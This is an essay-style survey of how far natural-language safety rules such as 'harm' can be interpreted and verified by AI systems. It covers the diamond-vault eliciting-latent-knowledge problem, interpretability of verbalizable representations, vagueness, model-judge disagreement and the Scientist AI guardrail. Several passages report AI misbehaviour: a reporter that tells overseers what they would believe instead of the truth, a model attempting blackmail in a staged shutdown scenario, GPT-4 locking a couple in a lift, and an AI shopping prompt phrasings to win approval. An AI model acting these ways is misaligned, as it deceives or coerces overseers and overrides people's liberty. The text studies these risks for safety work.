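Their main example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many doors and machines to keep thieves out, and it relies on a predictor, a network trained to forecast what the security camera will show. Now the predictor is given a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may well have to represent the theft. The people watching the video will see what looks like the diamond, and they would like to ask, "Is the diamond still there?"

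So the engineers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. They train it on cases in which people can work out the right answer for themselves. Write *z* for the internal state and *v*(*z*) for the video that the predictor forecasts from it. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A direct translator answers with what *z* implies about the diamond.
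- A human simulator answers with what a person who watched *v*(*z*) would believe about the diamond.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever the people who label the training cases are right, so the direct translator can't have a lower training error. Their answers differ when the video fools people, which is the situation the engineers wanted a reporter for. If the labellers missed a theft in a few training cases, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

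The English question is clear, and it separates the safe outcome from the unsafe one. The failure is in how the words are interpreted, much as Putnam described. For the human simulator, "the diamond is there" in effect means "the diamond would appear to an observer to be there", and this interpretation fits every example it has been given. Lewis would say that real diamonds are a more natural category than apparent ones. They may be, but the beliefs of human observers are also part of the world, and a good predictor of human behaviour needs to represent them too. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis reduces the candidate interpretations to a handful, the wrong one might therefore still be among them.

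Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked by proposing a training method and then looking for any conceivable case in which it would fail. Engineers could favour the simpler reporter, but if the predictor represents the vault in very foreign terms, a direct translation might be more complicated than a simulation of a person. They could favour the faster reporter, but translation might also take longer. They could give the labellers AI assistants, so that fewer thefts fool them, but some thefts might fool the assistants as well. None of the methods they considered survived in the worst case, though real systems may be kinder than that. (The Scientist AI mentioned earlier is one proposed way round the problem.)

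The worst cases usually involve an ontology mismatch, meaning that the machine divides the world into objects and properties that don't correspond to ours. A similar mismatch arises between old and new scientific theories. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. The question "How much caloric is in the kettle?" has no straightforward answer for someone who thinks in terms of moving molecules, but "Will the kettle burn me?" makes sense under either theory. This gives some reason for optimism about safety specifications, which mostly concern outcomes like burns rather than theoretical concepts like caloric. There is less reason for optimism about specifications that rest on a theory, as many in medicine and economics do.

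### Which internal representations a model can put into words

Researchers can now examine the inside of a language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it is ready to express in words. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, which also published the work.

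A language model passes each piece of text through a series of layers, and at every layer the current state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in *h* at one layer affects the model's final state, for the current word and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

*J* = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)].

This average gives, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in which changing the state makes the model more likely to write that word at some point. When the state points strongly in the direction for "spider", the method lists "spider" as an active word, even if the model never writes it.

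These directions affect the model's reasoning as well as its speech. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activates its "spider" component and then answers 8. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, animals, months and numbers, 76 produced the answer that fitted the new word, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. So the model often uses a single word-like representation for many purposes, roughly as one would expect if it has a concept of China and not just habits involving the word.

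At any moment, about 25 word directions were active above chance, and this verbalizable part accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state. The researchers then divided the model's full representation of particular concepts into a verbalizable part, typically 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping only the verbalizable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the remainder.

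The role of the rest is less clear, but it does affect what the model writes. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations. The model then said the language was "French" and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width while no number for the width was active in verbalizable form. When someone asked for the length of a line, the number became active in that form and the model reported it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the difference to that between adjusting your posture without noticing and planning a shopping trip.

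None of this shows that the other nine-tenths contains facts English cannot state. The width of a line is easy to state, and many of the features the researchers identified outside the verbalizable part concern grammar and bookkeeping. But a model can evidently act on information that it isn't ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the verbalizable part is sufficient, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass it if training had made the behaviour automatic enough.

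The most encouraging results for the diamond problem are cases where the active words revealed something that the output left out. When a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model's reply didn't mention them, but while it was reading them the active words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In a staged scenario in which an executive plans to shut the model down, "fake" and "fictional" were active early on. After the researchers removed these and similar words from Sonnet 4.5's internal state, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

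Still, the method would not settle whether the diamond is in the vault. It produces a list of single words without showing how they relate. If "diamond", "gone" and "guard" are all active, the diamond may be gone, the guard may believe that it is, or the guard may have gone. Concepts that need several words may not show up clearly, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the method finds almost nothing, perhaps because nothing verbalizable is there or because the method can't detect it. Above all, the method identifies the direction for "diamond" by what makes the model output "diamond", and a human simulator also outputs "diamond" when it predicts that people will see one. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

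### Common ground

People in conversation rely mostly on their shared situation to make clear what their words mean. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that an AI system can't be reliable unless its world model includes the common ground between it and its users. In pragmatics, the study of how people use language in conversation, common ground means the facts that both speakers take for granted. These include facts about each other's minds, such as that each speaker knows there is a fire and knows that the other knows it.

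Worden illustrates this with a short conversation. One person says that "he" will come, the other replies that they will set off "then", and the first asks where to. If Fred is the only other person in sight, "he" is Fred. "Then" is the time of Fred's arrival, because the previous remark made that time prominent. Whether Fred is going with them depends on what else the two speakers know. Each remark also adds to the common ground, so after the last one both speakers know that the first doesn't know where they are going.

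Worden claims that language models have no common ground because they contain patterns of words and no facts, and he says this is why they make things up. He does not test this claim, and the strong version is hard to reconcile with the experiment on the spider and the ant, in which changing one unspoken concept changed the answer appropriately. The evidence better supports his call for stability. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were active in verbalizable form at any point, although a model can also look back at the text.

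He wants engineers to build the common ground with conventional software so that they can prove things about it, and he describes a working program of this kind from 2025. He says its mathematics can establish that the speaker's and listener's versions of the common ground still match after each remark. That guarantee would be valuable, but it covers two copies of the program's own model of conversation, so it doesn't extend to a person in a kitchen, who isn't running the program.

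A verifier that checks a finished formula does not need common ground, because the formula has no pronouns to interpret. Common ground is needed earlier, to work out what the user's instructions mean, and also when the specification concerns what people know or believe, as a rule against deception does. Worden concedes that the available theories are poor in the second case. People often misjudge what others think of them, and a machine usually has less evidence than they do. He suggests that the world model should represent this ignorance with wide ranges of probability, which would cause more actions to be blocked.

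Suppose the elderly woman's daughter leaves the robot a note: "When he comes, don't let her have any of what he brings." A carer who knows that a neighbour visits on Fridays with a small child and brings satay will understand it at once. The robot may know everything about peanuts and still not know whether "her" means the woman or the child. The daughter could have avoided the problem by using names, though the note would have been slightly longer. Since she didn't, a conservative verifier should not let the robot serve the satay to either of them.

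## Vague and open-ended words such as harm

Suppose the daughter rewrites her note with everyone's name in it and adds "Don't do anything that harms my mother" at the end. The robot can now identify whom she means, but it still can't tell from the note whether to pour her mother a third glass of wine. The daughter and the carer might disagree about that, even though both speak perfect English. For people and machines to share a meaning, the words must also be definite enough that both reach the same answer in the cases a verifier has to decide.

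### Four kinds of indefiniteness

In the best-known test case, from 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases. Those cases are debatable for different reasons, so a remedy for one kind may not help with another.

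A word is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings. "Vehicle" usually means something that carries people or goods, but painters also use it for the oil that carries a pigment. On the park's sign, the context excludes the painters' meaning. Context helps less with "Cause no harm", because the meanings of "harm" are more alike. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model told to minimise harm might count only physical injury, or might include damage to feelings and reputations, and could switch between the two unpredictably.

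A word is vague if it has borderline cases even when everyone has the same meaning in mind. *Speaking of Language* (2026) gives the example of whether the park rule covers skateboards. Measuring the skateboard wouldn't help, since the doubt is about the word. "Harm" is vague too. A bad burn is harm and a slight reddening of the skin probably isn't, but nobody can say exactly where harm begins.

A word has open texture if a case could arise that nobody had in mind when the word took on its meaning. Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 with examples such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size. People might not know whether to keep calling it a cat. Speakers can remove known vagueness by drawing a line, but they can't draw one for a case they haven't imagined. Officials writing a park's vehicle rule in 1958 could have defined "vehicle" carefully by wheels and weight and still not settled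 whether the rule covered a delivery drone hovering above the grass. Similarly, it is unclear whether a care robot harms a widow by comforting her in the voice of her dead husband.

Finally, a word is contested if people who know all the facts disagree about what it should cover. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a ban on vehicles in the park, where everyone knows what an ambulance is but people disagree about whether the ban should keep it out. Disputes about harm are often of this kind. He et al. told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later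 released them on the grounds that keeping them longer risked doing more harm than good. People who put liberty first would say that GPT-4 harmed the couple as soon as it locked the doors.

### What a verifier can do about indefinite words

The simplest response is to set a threshold. In the European Union, for example, an electric bicycle is exempt from the rules for motor vehicles if its motor provides at most 250 watts and stops helping at 25 kilometres per hour. A threshold easily removes vagueness, although it means that very similar machines can be classified differently. It doesn't remove open texture. If the park defines a vehicle as something with wheels, the drone isn't a vehicle, and a verifier will let it in without anybody noticing that the case was open to question.

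Another response is to leave the word indefinite and accept an output only if it is safe on every admissible reading, meaning every way of making the words precise that competent speakers could accept. This borrows from supervaluationism, a theory that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975, on which a vague sentence is true if it comes out true however one sharpens its words. If *R* is the set of admissible readings, the verifier accepts an output *o* only when

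safe*ᵣ*(*o*) for every *r* in *R*.

This approach has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether a skateboard is a vehicle. A plan to take the skateboard around the outside of the park passes either way, while a plan to take it through the park fails if a skateboard counts as a vehicle.

If a specification contains ten terms with two readings each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check, and with thirty terms there are more than a billion. Often the verifier can avoid most of this work. If each of ten rules contains just one of the terms, it can check each rule separately, which takes 20 checks. If one reading is stricter than the other, it can check only the stricter one. For example, a system that causes neither physical injury nor hurt feelings satisfies "Cause no harm" whether "harm" covers both or only physical injury. But checking one reading isn't enough for a rule such as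 "Tell her the truth unless it would harm her, and never harm her", because counting hurt feelings as harm loosens the requirement to tell the truth and tightens the ban on harm.

Refusals are often a bigger problem than computing time. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) describes a medical system that must minimise harm when it can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Treating the five might minimise total harm, while treating the one minimises the worst harm to any individual. Each choice fails on one reading of "harm", and treating nobody fails on both. If a plan must pass on every admissible reading, and the verifier admits every reading that somebody sincerely holds, few useful plans will pass. Somebody therefore has to decide which readings are admissible, and some readings will be borderline.

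The verifier can also refer doubtful cases to people. Of these responses, only this one works for contested words, and only if the people have the authority to decide. But it is slow, and it depends on the verifier to detect that a case is doubtful, which it will often fail to do when the case is new.

### Semantic self-verification and NP-completeness

When terms constrain each other, the verifier may not be able to check them one at a time. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026; first released January 2025) shows how hard even a simplified version of this task can be. It considers a set of instructions with *n* ambiguous terms, each with exactly two meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. The instructions include a statement about themselves, that at least one choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints. Semantic self-verification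 is the problem of determining whether that statement is true.

Young's example has three principles:

- "Be helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
- "Be honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Protect privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

A system that gives users what they request needs a record of the conversation, so this meaning of "helpful" is incompatible with the second meaning of "privacy". Correcting misconceptions may go against a user's request, so this meaning of "honest" requires the second meaning of "helpful". Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and the statement is true.

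The general problem is NP-complete. NP is the counterpart of coNP, with a short proof for every "yes" answer instead of every "no". Here the proof is a choice of meanings that anyone can check against the constraints. To show that semantic self-verification is as hard as anything in NP, Young translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as

*x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂ ∨ *x*₃,

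which reads "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". The problem is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause at once. The translation takes three steps:

1. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term.
2. "True" and "false" become that term's two meanings.
3. Each clause becomes a constraint. The clause above requires the first term to have its "true" meaning, or the second its "false" meaning, or the third its "true" meaning.

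A consistent choice of meanings therefore exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast method for semantic self-verification would also solve 3-SAT quickly, so there is probably no such method, as with the coNP-complete problems.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any actual set of safety rules is hard to check. Programs that solve such formulas routinely handle industrial problems with many thousands of variables, because those problems have a structure that the hardest formulas lack. Young concludes that an AI system that answers a complex semantic question very quickly can't have verified its interpretation completely. This doesn't follow for a small set of rules, since a computer can try all eight combinations in the example in far less than a thousandth of a second.

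The theorem also concerns only whether the rules have at least one consistent reading, whereas a conservative verifier has to know whether an output is safe on every consistent reading. That is at least as hard in the worst case, because one consistent reading on which the output is unsafe is enough to refute it. The theorem also doesn't address how to find out which of the five consistent readings the people who wrote the principles intended. It assumes that somebody has already listed the meanings of each term, and open texture is a reason to doubt that anyone can complete such a list for "harm".

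### The argument that nobody can fully specify harm

In *What is Harm?*, Young claims to show that complete specification is impossible. Let *O* be the truth about whether a randomly chosen situation is harmful, and let *V* be the verdict that the specification gives. (Young uses different letters.) The entropy *H*(*O*) measures in bits how uncertain *O* is before anybody consults the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *V*) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. The central theorem is that

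*I*(*O*; *V*) < *H*(*O*),

so that some uncertainty about harm always remains. Spelled out, the proof runs as follows:

1. Harm is external to the specification, because what is harmful doesn't depend on what somebody has written down.
2. If something is external to a specification, it contains information that the specification lacks.
3. A perfect specification would lack no information about harm.
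4. So no specification of harm is perfect.

The first premise is plausible and the third is true by definition, but the second is false. At the waterworks, the chlorine limit of 5 mg/L is a fact about human bodies, external to every rulebook. Yet the rule "Refuse water above 5 mg/L" always gives the right verdict, so the two quantities are equal. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about its territory. But a map can show which side of a border every town is on, and a safety specification only has to sort situations into two groups.

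Young also offers a second argument, as a conjecture, based on disagreement about meaning. If *P*(*m*) is the share of people who give the word "harm" the meaning *m*, its semantic entropy is

*H*(*S*) = −Σ *P*(*m*) log₂ *P*(*m*).

If half of people count only physical injury as harm and half also count distress, *H*(*S*) is one bit. Young argues that if *H*(*S*) is above zero, *H*(*O*) is too, and that the specification must then miss something. The first step fails because people can disagree about the meaning of harm and still agree about every meal that a kitchen robot might serve, since poisoning counts as harm under both meanings. The second fails because an *H*(*O*) above zero means only that some situations are harmful and others aren't. If 24 percent of situations are harmful, *H*(*O*) is about 0.8 bits, even if everybody agrees which ones they are.

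A simpler argument does hold, and it doesn't depend on information theory. "Harm" is a contested word, and when people disagree about a particular case because they mean different things by it, no specification can match what all of them mean.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would rule out only perfect specification. The remaining gap could be so small that it mattered once in a billion cases, and the theorem doesn't distinguish errors that poison people from errors that waste water. Young proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *V*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of safety, with a lower ratio meaning more danger. The waterworks example shows why this is a poor measure. With the same spread of concentrations as before, a rule that rejects all water above 4 mg/L never approves unsafe water but has a ratio of about 0.61, while a rule that rejects all water above 5.1 mg/L has a ratio of about 0.93, even though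 roughly one in fifty of its approvals is unsafe.

Young considers the objection that doctors save lives without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every area of life, and don't share human values by nature. Those are good reasons to demand a better specification of an AI's task than of a doctor's, but they don't show that an adequate one is impossible. Young also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, which would favour the waterworks over the lift.

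### How far people agree when they apply a rule

Courts need to know how ordinary people understand words, and US Chief Justice John Roberts has suggested from the bench that polling a hundred English speakers might be the most useful way to find out. In one experiment of this kind, reported in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) asked 115 people whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. One rule banned dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. In some stories, a character violated only the rule's wording, for example with a well-behaved guide dog, or only its purpose, for example with a squawking parrot. The other rules concerned vehicles in the park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals.

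Both wording and purpose affected people's judgments, so a reader who considered only one would not match them. People's ratings of the same case also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.16. This was about twice that of repeated answers from GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers had tuned the randomness of the models' answers to match people's as closely as possible. On average, the models' ratings followed people's closely, including on stories written after their training data ended. But consistent answers from a model about a case don't show that people would agree about it.

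People agree much more about rules that involve counting. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested six ways of asking for an exact number of something in a text. Human readers unanimously took two of the wordings to require the exact number, and took the other four that way in 90 to 95 percent of judgments. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was still only 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, because people would then often agree by chance. Changing from the standard wording to the other unanimously understood one reduced language models' compliance by 12.2 percentage points, so compliance can depend on how a rule is phrased even when people agree on what it means.

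### How far language models agree

AI developers increasingly write rules for their models in ordinary language, in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and use language models to judge whether outputs comply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full specification and asked them to judge 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Claude and o3 agreed in 67.5 percent of cases, Claude and Gemini in 72.4 percent, and o3 and Gemini in 76.8 percent. Claude and o3 would have agreed about half the time if they had flagged responses at random at those rates. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 for the three models together, where 1 is perfect agreement.

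Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. Claude marked the response as factually inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories, while o3 marked it as accurate because everything in it was true. The word "accurate" is unclear about whether omissions count. The researchers designed their scenarios to bring values into conflict, so these figures probably overstate how often models disagree about ordinary requests.

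He and colleagues used ordinary conversations and still found much disagreement. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 56 rules and had five open models judge whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent. The models disagreed much less on some other rules, so the wording evidently matters.

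Several remedies reduce disagreement. He and colleagues found that models were usually more consistent when told to follow a particular method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. *UDHRBench* (2026), which has models judge violations of human rights, found that adding examples to the instructions raised the agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini from a kappa of 0.69 to 0.77. Rewording had the largest effect. He and colleagues had a model revise five rules and measured disagreement among twelve methods of interpretation, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. For the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when "minimize overall threats" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm".

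But making a rule more consistent may also change what it requires. In another revision, "must discourage and oppose torture" became "must not promote or condone torture", with similar changes for slavery and cruelty. A recipe for lemon cake arguably breaks the first version, because it does nothing to discourage torture, but it clearly satisfies the second. Since most conversations have nothing to do with torture, much of the improvement may have come from removing this ambiguity. Most of the seven people who compared the final revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule no longer requires a model to speak up against torture when the subject comes up.

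Judges can also agree and still be wrong. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against a rule in OpenAI's specification about preventing imminent harm. The rule requires the assistant to try to prevent harm, but also to give only generic advice and include a disclaimer. When models gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the judges followed the rule's wording and marked the answers as violations, even though resuscitation can keep someone alive after their heart stops. The best remedy was probably to rewrite the rule, since it combined two aims without specifying which takes priority.

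Some American judges have begun to consult models. Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. Joshua Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for more than an hour on a 98-degree day (about 37 °C). The answer to the second question is hardly in doubt, but *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution about closer cases. The study put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine phrasings, such as asking whether the customer is covered or whether the model disagrees that he is. Slight changes in wording could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same disputes. A party that wanted a particular ruling, or an AI system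 seeking approval for a plan, could try several phrasings and submit the one that worked.

### Incomplete contracts and the role of courts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which would state what follows from every action in every possible situation. In practice nobody can write one, because the parties can't imagine everything that might happen, and thinking through and drafting what they can imagine takes time and money. Courts also can't verify some facts, and others are hard to describe unambiguously. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The paper concludes that the goals people give to AI systems will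 also be incomplete, and that this is routine and largely unavoidable.

One might reply that contracts work anyway because common sense covers the rest, as Smith said of the refrigerator. Suppose a removal firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks round the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that a court or her employer would treat care for the vase as an implied term, and she would feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will knock the vase over.

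Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept the reply but conclude that an AI system needs some way of consulting the laws and customs that complete a contract between people. They doubt that engineers could write those customs into the system, because the right action depends on so many circumstances. For example, the vase doesn't matter if the boxes contain equipment that a hospital needs urgently, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to the patients. On this view, "harm" can stay open-ended in a safety specification as long as someone with authority can settle what it means in a particular case.

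Courts do this partly by following precedent, so a decision about one skateboard also applies to the next. A verifier could do the same with a record of decided cases and refer only new kinds of case to people. Courts also reject some words as too vague. In 1971, the United States Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against gathering on the pavement in an "annoying" manner, because people couldn't tell what it prohibited. Courts demand definite words most strongly in criminal law, where people can lose their liberty by mistake, and the demand is at least as justified when a mistake could kill someone.

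The comparison is weakest on timing. Courts mostly rule after the event, when both sides know what happened and can argue about it, and the worker avoids the vase because she can predict what a court would decide. A verifier has to rule beforehand, based on a description of what is in the room. If the description leaves out the vase, the verifier has no way to recognise the case as doubtful and refer it to someone.

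## Natural-language statements as the variables of a world model

A verifier that works with probabilities can allow for a vase that nobody mentioned. If one room in fifty has something fragile on the floor, the verifier can count that risk against any plan to carry boxes across an unfamiliar room. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the most developed design of this kind, the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The system would estimate how likely an action is to cause a particular harm, and the main variables in its world model would be sentences that people can read. Few proposals depend so openly on the semantic sufficiency hypothesis. LawZero is still building the system, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

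### Claims of fact and records of what people said

A typical variable is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", an example from Bengio and colleagues. They exclude "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, and "Red is the best color", which expresses a preference. Adding context turns both into usable statements, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

The system would learn from roughly the same texts as today's language models, but much of what people write is false or self-serving. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite every text in one of two forms, a step it calls contextualization. Most texts become communication acts, which record that a named source said something at a particular time and place. "The Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward" is true, even though the claim it reports is false. The factual form is only for direct measurements,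 the outputs of computer programs, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that LawZero's system would only learn more about the people who make such claims.

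Contextualization also avoids some philosophical disputes. Everyone can accept that "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false, whatever they think about moral truth. But the accuracy guarantees therefore cover only claims with a definite truth value. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) answered a question about attackers who might plant falsehoods for the system to learn as facts. He said that anything from a web page would count only as something that somebody wrote, though engineers would have to verify that the text came from that page. An attack on the software that rewrites the text in this form could still succeed.

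### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is a neural network that takes two statements, *x* and *y*, and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of how likely *y* is if *x* is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

P(*y* | *x*, *D*),

the probability of *y* given *x* and all the contextualized records *D*. To define it, Bengio and colleagues start with all the causal models that someone could write as computer programs and give shorter programs more weight. They then shift weight towards the programs that best explain the records. Nobody can compute the result exactly, so the network can only approximate it.

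A Predictor counts as honest if its answers depend only on the starting weights and the records, and not on what might happen once somebody hears the answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio used an election to explain the danger of letting those effects shape the answers. If voters believe whatever a forecasting system says, it can name either candidate and be right. Rewarding the system for correct forecasts could therefore teach it to steer elections. LawZero forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer, and trains the Predictor on a fixed set of past records.

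A network's quick answers can contradict each other, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved ("latent") statements *z* that might bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and how likely *y* is given each one, and the system averages the results:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *Q*(*z* | *x*) · *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

During training, whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for it. For example, to predict that a plumber wrote "The joint is sound", the Explainer has to estimate whether the joint is sound, and may also consider whether the plumber wanted to go home early. This gives it practice with factual statements even on subjects where the records contain little except what people said.

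Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer needn't be trustworthy, because the neutral Predictor evaluates everything it proposes. This protects against false suggestions, because the Predictor can assign them a low probability, but it doesn't help with explanations that the Explainer never proposes.

### The guardrail

Suppose a waterworks asks whether to open a valve to a newly repaired main. A joint in the main may have a hidden crack that lets in dirty groundwater. The Predictor gives the crack a probability of 0.1. It puts the chance that people fall ill at 0.6 if there is a crack and 0.01 if there isn't. By the law of total probability, the overall chance that people fall ill is

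0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069.

Now suppose someone asks for the overall chance without mentioning a crack, and the Predictor outputs 0.02. This is incoherent because it contradicts the Predictor's answers to the narrower questions.

The error matters because the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability if the system abstains. It withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose people have a 0.01 chance of falling ill with the valve closed, and α is 1. The coherent figure of 0.069 gives a rise of about 2.0, so the valve stays closed. The direct answer of 0.02 gives a rise of only about 0.7, so the valve opens.

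A rise of 1 in the natural log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The guardrail therefore permits a risk of up to 2.7 percent when the baseline risk is 1 percent, and nearly 54 percent when the baseline is 30 percent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should choose the threshold according to the kind of harm.

In the same interview, he said that defining harm with a formula is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. He relies on the Predictor to hedge when a statement about harm has several interpretations. For example, a plan might have a 1 percent chance of causing harm if "harm" means physical injury, and a 30 percent chance if it includes distress. The baseline is 1 percent on both readings. If the Predictor assigns the readings equal probability, the overall figure is 15.5 percent, and the guardrail blocks the plan. If it assigns the wider reading a probability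 of only 1 percent, the figure is 1.3 percent, and the plan passes. Hedging therefore protects people less than a conservative verifier that requires safety on every admissible reading, though it also blocks fewer useful plans.

Hedging also assumes that there is a right reading. A contested word like "harm" may not have one, and more records won't settle whether GPT-4 harmed the couple in the lift. Bengio and colleagues leave designers to choose which events count as harmful, a question they call very difficult and don't resolve.

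### A test of coherence

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current language models obey the law of total probability. None of them had any Scientist AI training, so the test measures how far ordinary training already goes. Each problem gave the model some records from which it had to infer an unstated fact. In one, three sources reported on whether a textile plant would close, and a table showed how often some of them had been right before. The model had to say how likely the plant was to close, how likely the *Vigoum Gazette* was to be a careful source, and how likely the closure was if the *Gazette* was careful or careless. It answered each question without seeing its other answers. The correct answers fit together:

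0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measured incoherence by the residual, the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the probability implied by the other answers. In the valve example, the residual is about −1.3. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the main comparison uses 90 problems. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent incoherence from random variation.

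| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent part | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

All figures are in log-odds. The persistent part can exceed the average because it comes from fewer problems and gives extra weight to large residuals. The direct answers of the two most coherent models differed from the implied figures by less than 2 percentage points on average. The persistent part was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It varied from problem to problem, so a fixed correction couldn't remove it. Longer reasoning didn't help either. DeepSeek used about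 40 times as many reasoning tokens (chunks of text) per answer as GPT-6.1 Sol.

The models were nearly coherent on simple problems that stated every probability. They did worst on problems that gave evidence in words, such as "most sources are careful", and asked about a combination of several claims. The average residual there was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Much of the evidence in contextualized texts would also be in words.

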